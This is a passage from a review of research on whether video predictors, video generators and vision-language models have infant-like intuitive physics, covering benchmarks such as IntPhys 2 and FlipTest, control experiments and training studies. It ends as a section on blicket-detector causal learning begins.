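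Some of these failures may be due to limited memory. In InfLevel's gravity test, a person shows the camera a cup, which may have its bottom cut out, and later drops an object into it. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so when the object drops, it has no record of whether the cup has a bottom. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as though every cup were intact, and V-JEPA's scores rose. But the untrained networks' scores rose too, which suggests that the relabelled pairs contained some other cue to the right answer. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the failures on collisions are due to the low frame rate and the rarity of such events in the training video.

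For each property in GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues used whichever number of context frames gave the best score. They are open about this and describe the results as the best the model can achieve. The choice would still worry an infant researcher, because it is a little like deciding after the experiment which seconds of each baby's looking to count. When they fixed the context at two frames throughout, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance. IntPhys did not need this tuning, so its 98 percent is the most secure of the three results.

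Later models have not improved steadily on these scores. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports that a retrained V-JEPA 2, the successor model, scored 96.9 percent on IntPhys but only 53.0 percent on GRASP and 57.4 percent on InfLevel. *Time-JEPA* (2026) trains a video predictor with recorded physical measurements as well as video. This model scored 57.8 percent on 2,048 GRASP pairs, 2.2 points more than a matched model trained on video alone.

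### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA scored close to perfect on IntPhys, so the test could no longer measure progress. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 videos covering permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the expectation that objects keep their shape and structure).

Like the original, it groups videos in fours. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, and two of the four videos have a brick in the way. With or without the brick, the ball changes course in one video and rolls straight on in the other. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it. A model whose error is always larger when the ball changes course will get one pair right and the other wrong, so a bias toward one kind of motion yields exactly 50 percent.

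| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4B) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

*Accuracy in percent, as reported by Bordes and colleagues. Guessing gives 50.*

The gap between people and the video predictors is probably wider than the table suggests. People saw one video at a time, after ten ordinary examples, and rated how plausible it was. The predictors had the easier task of comparing the two videos in a pair, and on single videos they were even closer to chance. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues also report each model's best result from about a dozen settings.

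The Cosmos result in the table also complicates the contrast between latent and pixel prediction. Cosmos is a video generator that reached 85 percent on IntPhys, even though Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors because its compressed code exists to reconstruct images. So predicting an abstract description may help, but a model can do well on the simpler test without it.

Bordes and colleagues think the demand on short-term memory is a notable cause of IntPhys 2's greater difficulty. Every violation involves something going out of view, often for longer than in the older sets, and V-JEPA's trouble with the cups fits this explanation. The scenes are also photorealistic, with moving shadows and complicated backgrounds, and in many of them the camera turns away from an object and back. Camera movement can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly when the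 camera stayed still. Realism alone doesn't explain the difficulty either, since V-JEPA 2 scored 54 percent on the plainest scenes and 59 percent on the most realistic.

More than a year later, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, trained a simple classifier to sort IntPhys 2 videos into possible and impossible, using the internal states of a large V-JEPA 2 model. The classifier was right 57.9 percent of the time on scenes it had not trained on. The same method got 49.2 percent with VideoMAEv2 and 50.0 percent with basic statistics of colour and movement, so V-JEPA 2 does contain some usable information about physics, but not much.

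### Does a child's view of the world help?

Internet video consists largely of edited clips that adults filmed for other adults, and a model may learn more about objects from video of what a baby sees. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* describes a test of this idea with SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A V-JEPA model trained only on SAYCam scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, compared with 52 percent for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than 1.73 million hours of video.

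The paper gives SAYCam's size as 0.01 percent of V-JEPA 2's data, though its own hour counts put the figure closer to 0.03 percent. Either way, a model trained on a tiny fraction of the usual data did about as well as the leading one. But neither model had learned much that the test could detect, so the result doesn't show that a child's experience is thousands of times more instructive. Two other models, trained on a few hundred hours or less, scored 53 and 54 percent. For individual pairs, the error curves of the possible and impossible videos were so similar that a little noise could determine which had the higher average.

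When every model fails a hard test, an easier one is more informative. Xu and Cai trained their model on part of BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of head-camera footage, and tested it on the original IntPhys, which is easier. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent before training to the mid-fifties. On Physical Concepts, another set of simulated videos, it stayed near 50 percent.

When Garrido and colleagues cut a V-JEPA model's training data to 128 hours of instructional videos, less viewing than a two-month-old has had, the model still scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys property. The head-camera models may have done worse because they had too little training, not because of the kind of video they saw. Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so their model went through its 128 hours about two thousand times. Xu and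 Cai estimate that their BabyView model processed about 1,500 hours in all, and the SAYCam model only about 260. The head-camera models also had smaller encoders than the leading models. Nobody has yet settled the question by training the same network on both kinds of video for the same number of steps.

### What follows about innate knowledge

Core knowledge psychologists hold that infants have built-in or very early systems for representing objects. V-JEPA, like the networks trained on a chick's views, weakens the argument that early experience is too limited to teach infants to represent objects.

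The results do not show that infants learn this way, since the model reviewed the same week of video two thousand times and infants do not repeat their experience like that. V-JEPA's success with years of video also does not explain how Wood's chicks succeeded after a few days with an object that had never been out of sight.

V-JEPA has built-in structure too. Garrido and colleagues found that the details of the masking made little difference on IntPhys. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by about five points, compared with about 20 points on recognising actions in video. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored close to chance on IntPhys. If that difference comes from what the network has to predict, as Garrido and colleagues believe, then V-JEPA's designers supplied something important when they chose the learning task. Evolution could similarly have given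 infants a readiness to learn about objects without any knowledge of them. The two models also differed in their training data, so Garrido and colleagues' explanation is reasonable but unproven.

The failure of the head-camera models doesn't show that infants have innate knowledge either. Those models received flat video with no sound or touch and no signal about how the child was moving. Infants have two eyes, can reach for things, and choose where to look. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* suggests that the models may have failed because they couldn't act, which fits Baillargeon's proposal about how infants learn the details of support. Comparing a V-JEPA model with infants would provide much evidence about what infants are born with only if the model had all of these advantages.

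### Does the error rise where the violation is?

A surprise score averages the prediction error over the whole picture. If a ball passes through a wall and the prediction for a patch of floor elsewhere in the same video happens to be slightly worse, the error on the floor can produce the correct answer.

Xu and Cai checked for this by marking where and when each violation becomes visible. They found the first frame in which the object differs between the two videos. From that frame on, they marked the patches in which it differs. This let them calculate a local surprise score from those patches alone and compare it with the usual global score.

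The local and global scores can have opposite signs. In one pair of videos, the local score was +0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169. The model's error rose at the violation, but averaging over the rest of the picture made the global score negative. In another pair, the global score was +0.000739, a pass by the usual rule, while the local score was −0.0318. The model had predicted the impossible video better than the possible one at the place where the impossible event happened, but errors elsewhere made the global score positive.

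Across 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, the local and global scores were both right on 47 and both wrong on 60. They disagreed on the other 43 (28.7 percent), with the local score right on 24 and the global score right on 19. These counts come from the BabyView model early in its training, at step 10,000 of 83,250, when the local score was right on 71 pairs and the global score on 66, both slightly below half. Two measures that carry almost no information about the right answer will often disagree, so the 43 pairs show that the scores can disagree, but not how often they would in a good model.

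The comparison across models is more troubling, because their ranking depends on which score is used. On continuity in Physical Concepts, the SAYCam model scored about 80 percent globally, which most researchers would report as a success, but only 54 percent locally. The large original V-JEPA scored about 68 percent globally and 73 percent locally, so its result on continuity looks more genuine.

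A localized surprise score can still mislead. In one IntPhys pair, three of the models had a lower error on the impossible video at the marked spot. Xu and Cai suspect that the possible video contained a moving object there and the impossible one did not. An empty floor is easier to predict than a rolling ball, even when the ball should be there.

### Controls from the nursery

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that a good benchmark score does not separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to model change over time. An object that teleports breaks a physical law, but it also moves in a way that almost nothing in ordinary video does, so a model's high surprise score could reflect either. Researchers who study infants spent decades ruling out alternative explanations of this kind, and studies of video models need to do the same.

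In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) transformed ordinary videos to separate knowledge of physics from sensitivity to low-level motion statistics. Flipping a video left to right keeps it physically possible. Turning it upside down or playing it backwards makes it impossible if gravity or momentum is involved, since things then fall upwards or speed up without a cause. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion, so a model that has learned physics should have a higher error on upside-down and reversed videos, but not on mirrored ones.

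V-JEPA showed this pattern on GRASP but not on IntPhys, where it had its best result. On IntPhys, it showed surprise at the mirrored videos but not at the upside-down or reversed ones. The lack of surprise at reversed videos is partly understandable, because a ball rolling at a steady speed looks physically plausible in either direction. The surprise at mirrored videos is harder to explain, especially since V-JEPA's training included left-right flips. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about the model were too strong. Their evidence does not show what the model responds to instead.

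Hristov and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the drawbridge control, which kept the screen's full swing but removed the violation. In their test, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, and at platform height it either stopped or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the opening, and the reverse is true of falling further. They rendered 256 versions of this set-up, gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames and measured its error on the rest.

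V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. On the platform, this tendency gives the wrong answer, because the model predicts a ball passing through a solid surface better than one coming to rest on it. Over the opening, the same tendency gives the right answer, so a benchmark that contained only openings would have made the model appear to understand support.

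Hristov and colleagues then used the error to detect impossible events, as someone monitoring a robot might. They set a threshold on separate scenes and flagged a video as impossible if its error exceeded that threshold. This method wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching violations and passing normal events, was 53.9 percent.

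Perceptual novelty is a problem here, as it was in the infant studies, though its effects are not always in the expected direction. In a set of videos of colliding and sliding objects, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame raised V-JEPA 2's average error, although a person would find a still picture very easy to predict. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error. For DINO-WM, a model that predicts the results of actions, one colour change raised the error by 0.050, while giving the model the wrong action raised it by 0.003. The model did use the information about actions, but an observer who saw only the size of the error could easily mistake a colour change for a violation of physics.

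By the standards they apply to each other's work, infant researchers would probably call V-JEPA's result on hidden objects in IntPhys promising and ask for a different set-up. The videos are closely matched, untrained networks fail, and several training runs give consistent results. Grouping the videos in fours rules out a simple preference for one ending. Because a screen covers the moment when the object vanishes, the model cannot identify the impossible video from unusual motion at that moment. But the result does not carry over to IntPhys 2, and the mirrored videos raise a doubt that nobody has resolved.

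The support result is weaker. Hristov and colleagues showed that a newer, closely related model can seem to understand support when it is responding only to the motion. They tested a different model on different scenes, so this does not refute V-JEPA's 98 percent on GRASP's support videos, but the GRASP result lacks the control that would rule out the same explanation. V-JEPA failed the original solidity tests, so there is little evidence that it understands solidity.

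### Other ways to look for expectations

Prediction error is one of several ways to measure surprise in a video model. For a video generator, researchers can instead estimate a video's likelihood, meaning how probable it is according to the model. LikePhys, a 2025 benchmark, uses 650 matched pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, across 12 kinds of scene, from bouncing balls to flowing rivers. A generator is correct when it assigns the higher likelihood to the possible video. The average accuracy of the 12 generators tested ranged from 39 to 56 percent.

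An average near 50 percent can hide consistent errors on individual scenes. On waving flags, eight of the twelve generators scored between 16 and 23 percent, so they assigned the impossible video a higher probability in about four pairs out of five. Guessing would have produced scores closer to 50 percent. As with V-JEPA 2 and the stopping ball, the measure picked up a consistent tendency that had little to do with whether the event could happen.

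A generator may also contain information that its likelihoods do not reflect. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied generators that make a video by gradually removing noise. They ran this process approximately in reverse, from a finished video back to noise. At each step they recorded the network's internal states and trained a simple classifier on them to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. For the generator WAN, the classifier averaged 81 percent accuracy on new videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71 percent for a classifier trained in the same way on V-JEPA 2. A classifier trained on the compressed video that the generators take as input scored only 50 percent, so the information must arise inside the network.

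This test is easier than any given to infants, because the classifier is trained on labelled examples of impossible events in the same style as the ones it will later classify. It may also pick up regularities of the benchmark that the generator never uses. Esmati and colleagues show that the information is available, but not that a model acts on it, a distinction that also applied to the toddlers in front of the four doors.

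The highest score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method that involves no video training. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame of a video into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, so the whole video traces a path. An ordinary video tends to trace a fairly smooth path, and an object that suddenly disappears puts a kink in it. The method measures how unevenly the path moves and bends, and picks the video with the less regular path as the impossible one.

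Individually, the four networks scored 78 to 81 percent on LikePhys and 59 to 62 percent on IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 scored slightly lower, at 57.5 percent. On IntPhys 2, a majority vote of the four reached 77.5 percent, and a rule that uses whichever network gives the strongest signal reached 93.3 percent, close to human accuracy.

The combined figures call for some caution. If four judges were each right 60 percent of the time, independently, at least one would be right in 97 percent of pairs. The combined accuracy would then depend on how well the rule identifies a judge that is right. In the paper's breakdown by difficulty, the majority vote also scores between 68 and 70 percent in every band, and the strongest-signal rule between 85 and 92. An overall score cannot be higher than the score in every band, so the headline numbers may reflect settings chosen separately for each physical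 property.

Even the modest single-network scores affect how we should interpret these benchmarks. A network that processes one frame at a time cannot remember a ball behind a screen or predict that it will come out. Internò and colleagues say that their networks neither represent physics nor reason about it. They also note that a video played backwards traces the same path, so the method could not tell a falling cup from a rising one. If this method can match V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, a score of around 60 percent on that benchmark is no evidence of object permanence.

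They also compared their measure with brain recordings from 16 adults who had watched one object go behind a screen and two come out. When the second object appeared, both the brain signal and the path of one network changed sharply. While the objects were hidden, the brain signal, which tracks how many objects a person is keeping in mind, stayed high, but the network's signal fell almost to zero.

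## Physical predictions in words and in generated video

Surprise tests supply both endings of an event, and a latent video predictor passes if its prediction is slightly closer to the possible one. For a box that hangs too far over the edge of a table, a vague prediction somewhere between staying and falling would pass if it were slightly closer to falling. A model that has to state or draw what the box will do must produce a single outcome, which people can check. The two tests differ much as looking and searching do in infants, who may look longer at an impossible event but still fail to search for a hidden object. A surprise score can also be right because of errors in parts of the picture unrelated to the box, as Xu and Cai found, whereas a video of the box falling is clearly a prediction about the box.

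Passing a stricter test is stronger evidence that a model has an expectation, but failing one is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model may have misread the picture, misunderstood the question or drawn the right event badly. When a model answers in words, it can also have a default, such as always answering "yes", which only matched items with opposite answers will expose.

There are also practical reasons to look at the output of video generators. *LikePhys* (2025) points out that surprise tests usually have a model continue given frames and then compare its pixels with the real ones, which doesn't suit a generator that works only from text. People also use the output directly, for instance to test robots and self-driving cars in generated scenes.

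### Early tests of vision-language models

*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024) turns violation of expectation into a yes-or-no question. It recreates 16 tests from infant research in a game engine, with 128 possible and 128 impossible videos for each. The model is given one video and must answer whether, for example, the ball's path is plausible. This is harder than V-JEPA's task of comparing two matched videos.

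Jassim and colleagues tested seven versions of four kinds of model: Video-LLaMA, PandaGPT, VTimeLLM and Video-ChatGPT. All seven scored 50 percent or less, while people were right about 80 percent of the time. These scores are weak evidence about the models' intuitive physics, because the models could barely follow what was on the screen. When asked which of four directions a ball was rolling in, none scored above 27 percent. When Jassim and colleagues replaced the videos with written descriptions, GPT-4 judged 75 percent of the events correctly. So at least one language model of that period had some of the right expectations and could apply them to text.

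*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results with photographs of 100 real wooden block towers. It tested Fuyu-8B, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter V2, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 did well at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom. They were also the only models to score slightly above chance when judging whether a tower was stable, and Claude 3's margin was small enough to be luck (p = 0.078). People averaged only about 66 percent on the stability judgements.

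The study also compared the models' judgements with people's, which is a more direct test of human-likeness. Only GPT-4V's judgements were related to people's. They explained about 7 percent of the variation in human judgements, while the average human judgement explained 35 percent. All the models in these two studies are several generations old, so their scores are useful mainly as a starting point.

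### Does the amount stay the same?

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In Piaget's test, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. Young children tend to think there is more water afterward, but by late childhood nearly everyone knows the amount is the same. Children learn conservation much later than object permanence, but it is a good test for models because they have to follow a change over time.

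In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 vision-language models on number, length, size and volume. The quantity stayed the same in 192 videos and changed in 192 matched controls. The models received between 3 and 16 frames of a video and chose among three answers, including that the quantities were the same. Six people who answered a sample of the questions were right 98 percent of the time.

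Many models scored between 40 and 80 percent on the conserving videos, which alone would have made them seem fairly competent, but most of them scored only 10 to 40 percent on the controls. Models that did better on one kind of video tended to do worse on the other (r = −0.51), as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they answered "same".

To find out where this default came from, Luo, Li and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images for 62 of the models. The models still answered "same" in 71 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the original answer. With the real frames, they answered "same" for only about 60 percent of the videos in which the quantity was conserved, so the pictures made them less likely to be right about these videos. They had evidently learned from text that quantities usually stay the same, but they could not check this against what they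 saw. The models typically make the opposite mistake from young children, who trust the look of the tall glass too much.

The strictest score counts a pair only if the model gets both the conserving video and its control right. Someone guessing among three answers would do this for one pair in nine, or 11 percent, so the study's chance level of 33.3 percent is too high. Of the 112 models, 82 scored below 10 percent, which is no better than guessing. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 33.3 percent. Some of the 27 models in between may have done a little better than guessing.

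Neither more frames nor hints about continuous change fixed the problem, and making the models reason step by step lowered their scores on number and length. The three strongest models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems that needed a numerical answer, using more than 3,300 combinations of video and text. Here too, the models relied more on what they had memorised than on the video, and they often gave answers that sounded plausible but were numerically wrong.

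### Learning by building towers

Baillargeon proposed that infants learn about support by putting things down and seeing some of them fall. Vision-language models may do badly at physical prediction because they learn from pictures rather than from interacting with objects. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested this idea by letting Qwen3-VL practise with simulated block towers.

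In one task, the top block of a tower was out of line, and the model had to say how far to move it sideways. In the interactive condition, it made 16 attempts at each image and received a reward for each. If the resulting tower was stable, the reward was

R = 20 · e^(−d²),

where d is the block's distance from the best position. A perfect move therefore earned 20 points, and a move that left the tower unstable earned zero at most. Training made the better attempts more likely. In the non-interactive condition, the model simply learned from examples of the best answer.

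Both versions became nearly perfect, with average rewards of 19.999 and 20. The researchers then put the loose block on the floor beside the tower. The model still only had to output how far to move the block sideways, but the distances were larger. Average rewards fell to slightly below zero for both versions. Versions trained to judge stability generalized no better beyond their training scenes. The one trained with interaction correctly judged 94 percent of new rendered towers but only 60 percent of photographs of real ones. The one trained without interaction scored 97 and 59 percent. Both scores on photographs are below the human average.

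These failures are more puzzling because, even before the extra training, a simple classifier could predict a tower's stability from the model's internal states, while the model itself judged stability much less accurately. The classifier probably succeeded because a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to show whether the tower is stable. In one sign of more general learning, an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, learned to judge stability faster if it had first been trained to move the top block.

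After 160,000 attempts at one task, Qwen3-VL had learned a narrow skill, not a general expectation about support. This is weak evidence against Baillargeon's account of infants, because the model output a number and received a score but never saw its own tower fall. In another version, it saw the results of two moves it had not chosen before choosing a third, but what it learned did not transfer to the single-image task. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained only small add-on modules in fairly small models. Longer practice with more varied objects might produce a different result.

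### Realistic video and correct physics

Video generators can be tested on physics without having to understand a question, and many were trained to continue videos. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested them with Physics-IQ, a set of 396 real videos of 66 events, each filmed twice from three angles. In one event, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck. The generator received either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and had to produce the next five seconds.

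The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A score of 100 means the two are as similar as two recordings of the same event. Among eight versions of six older generators, the best, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro had to tell which of two videos was generated and which was real, it identified Sora's correctly only 55.6 percent of the time.

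Motamed and colleagues found no significant relation between realism and physics scores, though eight data points are too few to rule one out. Sora often cut to a different camera angle, which lowers the score however well the objects behave. A more basic limitation of single-scene tests is that a generator may draw a convincing row of falling dominoes whether or not a duck is in the way, so a tester has to remove the duck and see whether the video changes.

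### FlipTest

*The Flip Test*, published in November 2026, applies this idea to 1,680 starting images. Its benchmark, FlipTest, has 10 simulated tasks, including the overhanging box, a seesaw and a ball above a pipe. It also has 15 tasks with realistic photographs, such as tossing a ring over a post. In each simulated task, a single quantity, m, decides the outcome. For the box, m is how far its centre is past the edge, so the box falls if m is positive and stays if m is negative.

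The benchmark has three levels:

- **Minimal pairs.** One image has m slightly below zero and the other has it equally far above. A model solves the pair only if it gets both outcomes right. There are 150 simulated and 150 photographic pairs.
- **Equal-sized control changes.** A model could seem sensitive to the edge if it changed its prediction whenever the picture changed. To check for this, each simulated task has 15 groups of four images, in which m is −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. In the box task, if δ is one centimetre, each step moves the box two centimetres, but only the middle step changes whether it falls.
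- **Dense sweeps.** Thirty positions per scene, most of them close to the edge, show where a model's prediction changes and how sharply. The sweeps cover four tasks, with four scenes for each.

The score for the control groups is called selective sensitivity:

selective sensitivity = flip rate on the middle step − average flip rate on the outer steps.

It is zero for a model that never changes its prediction and, on average, for one that changes it at random.

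All eleven video generators received the starting image and a short text describing both possible outcomes. For the simulated box, the text also included a note that the outcome depends on how far the box overhangs. The best generator, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3 percent of pairs on average, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. None of the eleven solved any of the 15 box pairs.

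On the control groups, the generators' selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. The vision-language model Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer on 61 percent of the steps that crossed the boundary and 15 percent of the others, a difference of 0.46. The same contrast appeared in the sweeps, where three of the generators were at most six percentage points more likely to show the event on the side of the boundary where it should happen. For two vision-language models, the difference was 58 and 62 points.

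Larger and more specialised generators were hardly better. The largest model in Nvidia's Cosmos family solved 13.7 percent of pairs, compared with 10.3 percent for an earlier one. A version of the generator Wan2.2 with extra training in visual reasoning scored 14.0 percent, the same as the original.

### How a score can fall below chance

It may seem odd that a generator can do worse than a coin. The explanation is that solving a pair requires two things, so that

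pair accuracy = f × r,

where f is the share of pairs in which the model shows different outcomes for the two images, and r is the share of those in which it has them the right way round. For a coin, both are one half, which gives 25 percent. A generator that makes every box fall has an f of zero. It solves no pairs, even though it is right about half the images.

Luo and colleagues publish counts for each generator, from which f and r can be calculated. These figures combine all eleven generators and cover the pairs in which both judges could tell what had happened and agreed about it.

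| | Different outcomes (f) | Right way round (r) | Pairs solved (f × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pairs | 11% | 59% | 6% |
| Photographic pairs | 28% | 85% | 24% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |

In the simulated scenes, the generators rarely changed the outcome, and when they did, they were not clearly better than chance at choosing the direction. In the photographic scenes, they still changed it too rarely, but usually in the right direction. Luo and colleagues suspect that familiar visual cues helped, such as a ring that is obviously wider than its post. Some of the photographic tasks also depend on a difference in kind rather than position, such as whether a brush has paint on it.

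The scoring is also strict. A pair counts as unsolved if the judges disagree about either video or find it unclear, which happened in 42 percent of simulated pairs. The table excludes those pairs, and the simulated score is still only 6 percent, so strict scoring isn't the main reason for the low results.

### Perceiving, predicting and drawing

To show what happens to the box, a system has to perceive where the box is, predict what will happen next and draw the result. A video generator does all three in one network. Luo and colleagues tried to find the weakest step by comparing the generators with systems that skip or separate some of these steps.

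| | Photographic pairs | Simulated pairs | Sweep images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 31.3 | 5.3 | – |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, told the outcome | 86.7 | 60.7 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly | 87.3 | – | 74.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring with code | 93.3 | – | over 99 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |

*Accuracy in percent, as reported by Luo and colleagues. A dash means that no figure is given here.*

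When the prompt states the outcome, for example that the box tips over the edge and falls, the generator only has to depict it. With these prompts, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved 73.7 percent of all pairs, up from 18.3 percent without them, and every other generator improved too. The best model still failed on about a quarter of pairs, so depicting a stated outcome is difficult, but this difficulty accounts for the smaller part of the failure.

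Gemini 4 Argon's direct answers show that the starting image usually contains enough information to predict the outcome. Its remaining weakness was precision, as it was right only 38 percent of the time at the sweep positions next to the boundary and did not pass 90 percent until the eleventh position away. When it wrote code to measure the image, accuracy at the nearest positions rose to 94 percent. Using code, it made only three mistakes across the 480 sweep images, all involving a seesaw that was almost level.

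Once the model had these measurements, predicting the outcome was easy. In another version, the model also had to rebuild the scene in a physics engine and run it. This changed the answer in only 4 of 761 cases, improving three and worsening one.

Luo and colleagues conclude that video generators fail mainly at reading the physical state of a scene. Their evidence distinguishes failures of drawing from other failures, but it doesn't fully distinguish failures of perception from failures of prediction. A vision-language model's success proves that the box's position is visible, but it doesn't prove that the generator missed it. The generator may represent the position internally without using it, as Qwen3-VL did with the stability of towers. Esmati and colleagues also used classifiers to find information about physical possibility inside generators. Training a similar classifier to read the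 box's position from a generator's internal states would help show whether the generator fails to perceive the position or fails to use it.

### Limits of FlipTest

FlipTest concentrates on cases near a boundary, where people make mistakes too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, both adults and children misjudged the tipping point. FlipTest compares the generators with other models, not with people. But the difficulty of these cases can't explain the whole result. In the easiest box pairs, one image shows a box with its centre 4.5 centimetres past the edge and little more than a quarter of its base on the desk. The generators also responded no more strongly at the far ends of the sweeps. They might still do better with scenes further from the boundary, such as a box in the middle of a desk or one with almost nothing beneath it.

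Model judges are another source of error. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled the outcome of each generated video. Motamed and colleagues had decided against using such models to score physics because they were not sensitive enough to violations. The judges in FlipTest had a simpler task, since they only had to report whether the box fell, however strangely it fell. They were not given the starting image or the correct answer.

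The two judges agreed on 85.8 percent of videos, and Gemini 3.6 Flash agreed with a human label on 79 percent of a sample of 600. If its errors were random, even a perfect generator would appear to solve only about 62 percent of pairs. The real ceiling is probably higher, since Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 reached 86.7 percent on photographic pairs when it was given the outcome. Still, some apparent failures must be the judges' mistakes. This gives vision-language models an advantage, because they answer in words and need no judge, but judging errors at this rate could not produce the gap between 31 and 87 percent.

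Only 59 of the 300 photographic images come from footage with a recorded outcome. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, and their correct answers follow from how the researchers made them. The answers in the simulated half are firmer because a physics engine confirmed all 300. But generators trained on natural video may do badly on that half simply because the scenes look unfamiliar, as Motamed and colleagues argue about synthetic tests in general. The generators' insensitivity appears in both halves, so neither weakness alone explains it well.

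Every test begins with a single still image, and most involve rigid objects. The results provide little evidence about whether generators can use motion they have already been shown, or keep track of an object after it goes out of view.

### Training object permanence into a generator

Video generators are also weak at keeping track of hidden objects. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten generators on scenes in which objects disappear from view and then return. A generator with object permanence should bring back the same object in the right place and condition, accounting for any change that was under way. None of the ten did this reliably.

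Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tried to teach object permanence directly. They designed 150 kinds of animated scene, 90 about object permanence and 60 about solidity, and rendered 10,000 clips of each kind. Some copy Baillargeon's experiments, with objects that pass behind screens or meet barriers. Others show a ball being hidden under one of three cups on a turntable. Each clip lasts five seconds and is split in two, usually just before the important event. The model receives the first half and has to generate the second, so it must produce the possible outcome itself rather than compare it with an impossible one.

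Zhang and colleagues trained Cosmos3-Nano, an existing video generator with 16 billion parameters, for one pass over 1.5 million clips. They then compared it with 13 other models on 300 new clips. Twenty people repeatedly chose the better of two continuations without knowing which model had made each. The researchers used human raters because they considered vision-language models unreliable judges of physics, based partly on the conservation tests.

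The trained model came third overall, winning 73 percent of its comparisons, although its videos had a much lower resolution than most of its rivals'. Two commercial generators, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first with 78 percent, but their lead was well within the margin of error. The trained model ranked first when a moving screen covered a group of objects and third on the other two kinds of permanence task, but only eighth on collisions. In one example, a ball rolled towards a barrier with a hole half the ball's width. The barrier stopped the ball in the trained model's video, but the ball went through in the videos from both top-ranked generators. People's overall preferences are therefore an imperfect measure of how well a model depicts solidity, especially as the raters also had to consider how natural the motion looked and how well the video matched the text.

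These results don't yet establish that the model acquired a general expectation. The 300 test clips come from the same 150 kinds of scene as the training clips, and the other 13 models had no such training. It is also unclear how much the test clips differ from the training clips. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that features such as the size of a hole vary between clips, but in another that the random variation affects only colours, materials and lighting. If the second description is accurate, the model may have passed some of the test by remembering events from the training clips. The ranks for each kind of task are also rough, because they rest on an average of only 5 to 14 comparisons per model.

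The ranking also omits the original Cosmos3-Nano, so there is no direct measure of how much the extra training clips helped. FlipTest could measure this for solidity and support, because the original model is among its eleven generators and solved 10.7 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues have released the trained version, and its score on the same pairs would show whether any of what it learned carries over to scenes its designers did not build.

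## Causal learning from evidence and from action

A model can learn from ordinary video that boxes fall off tables, because boxes fall much the same way everywhere. Video helps less with an unfamiliar machine, because a learner has to work out what its buttons do from how it responds. Causal priors affect how long that takes.

Psychologists often study this kind of learning with a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so the only way to identify them is to see what the box does. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in 2000.

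### Two rules that fit the same evidence

Suppose someone puts object D on the box three times and object E once, and the box stays dark each time. They then put D and F on it together twice, and it lights up both times. Which objects are blickets depends on how the box works.

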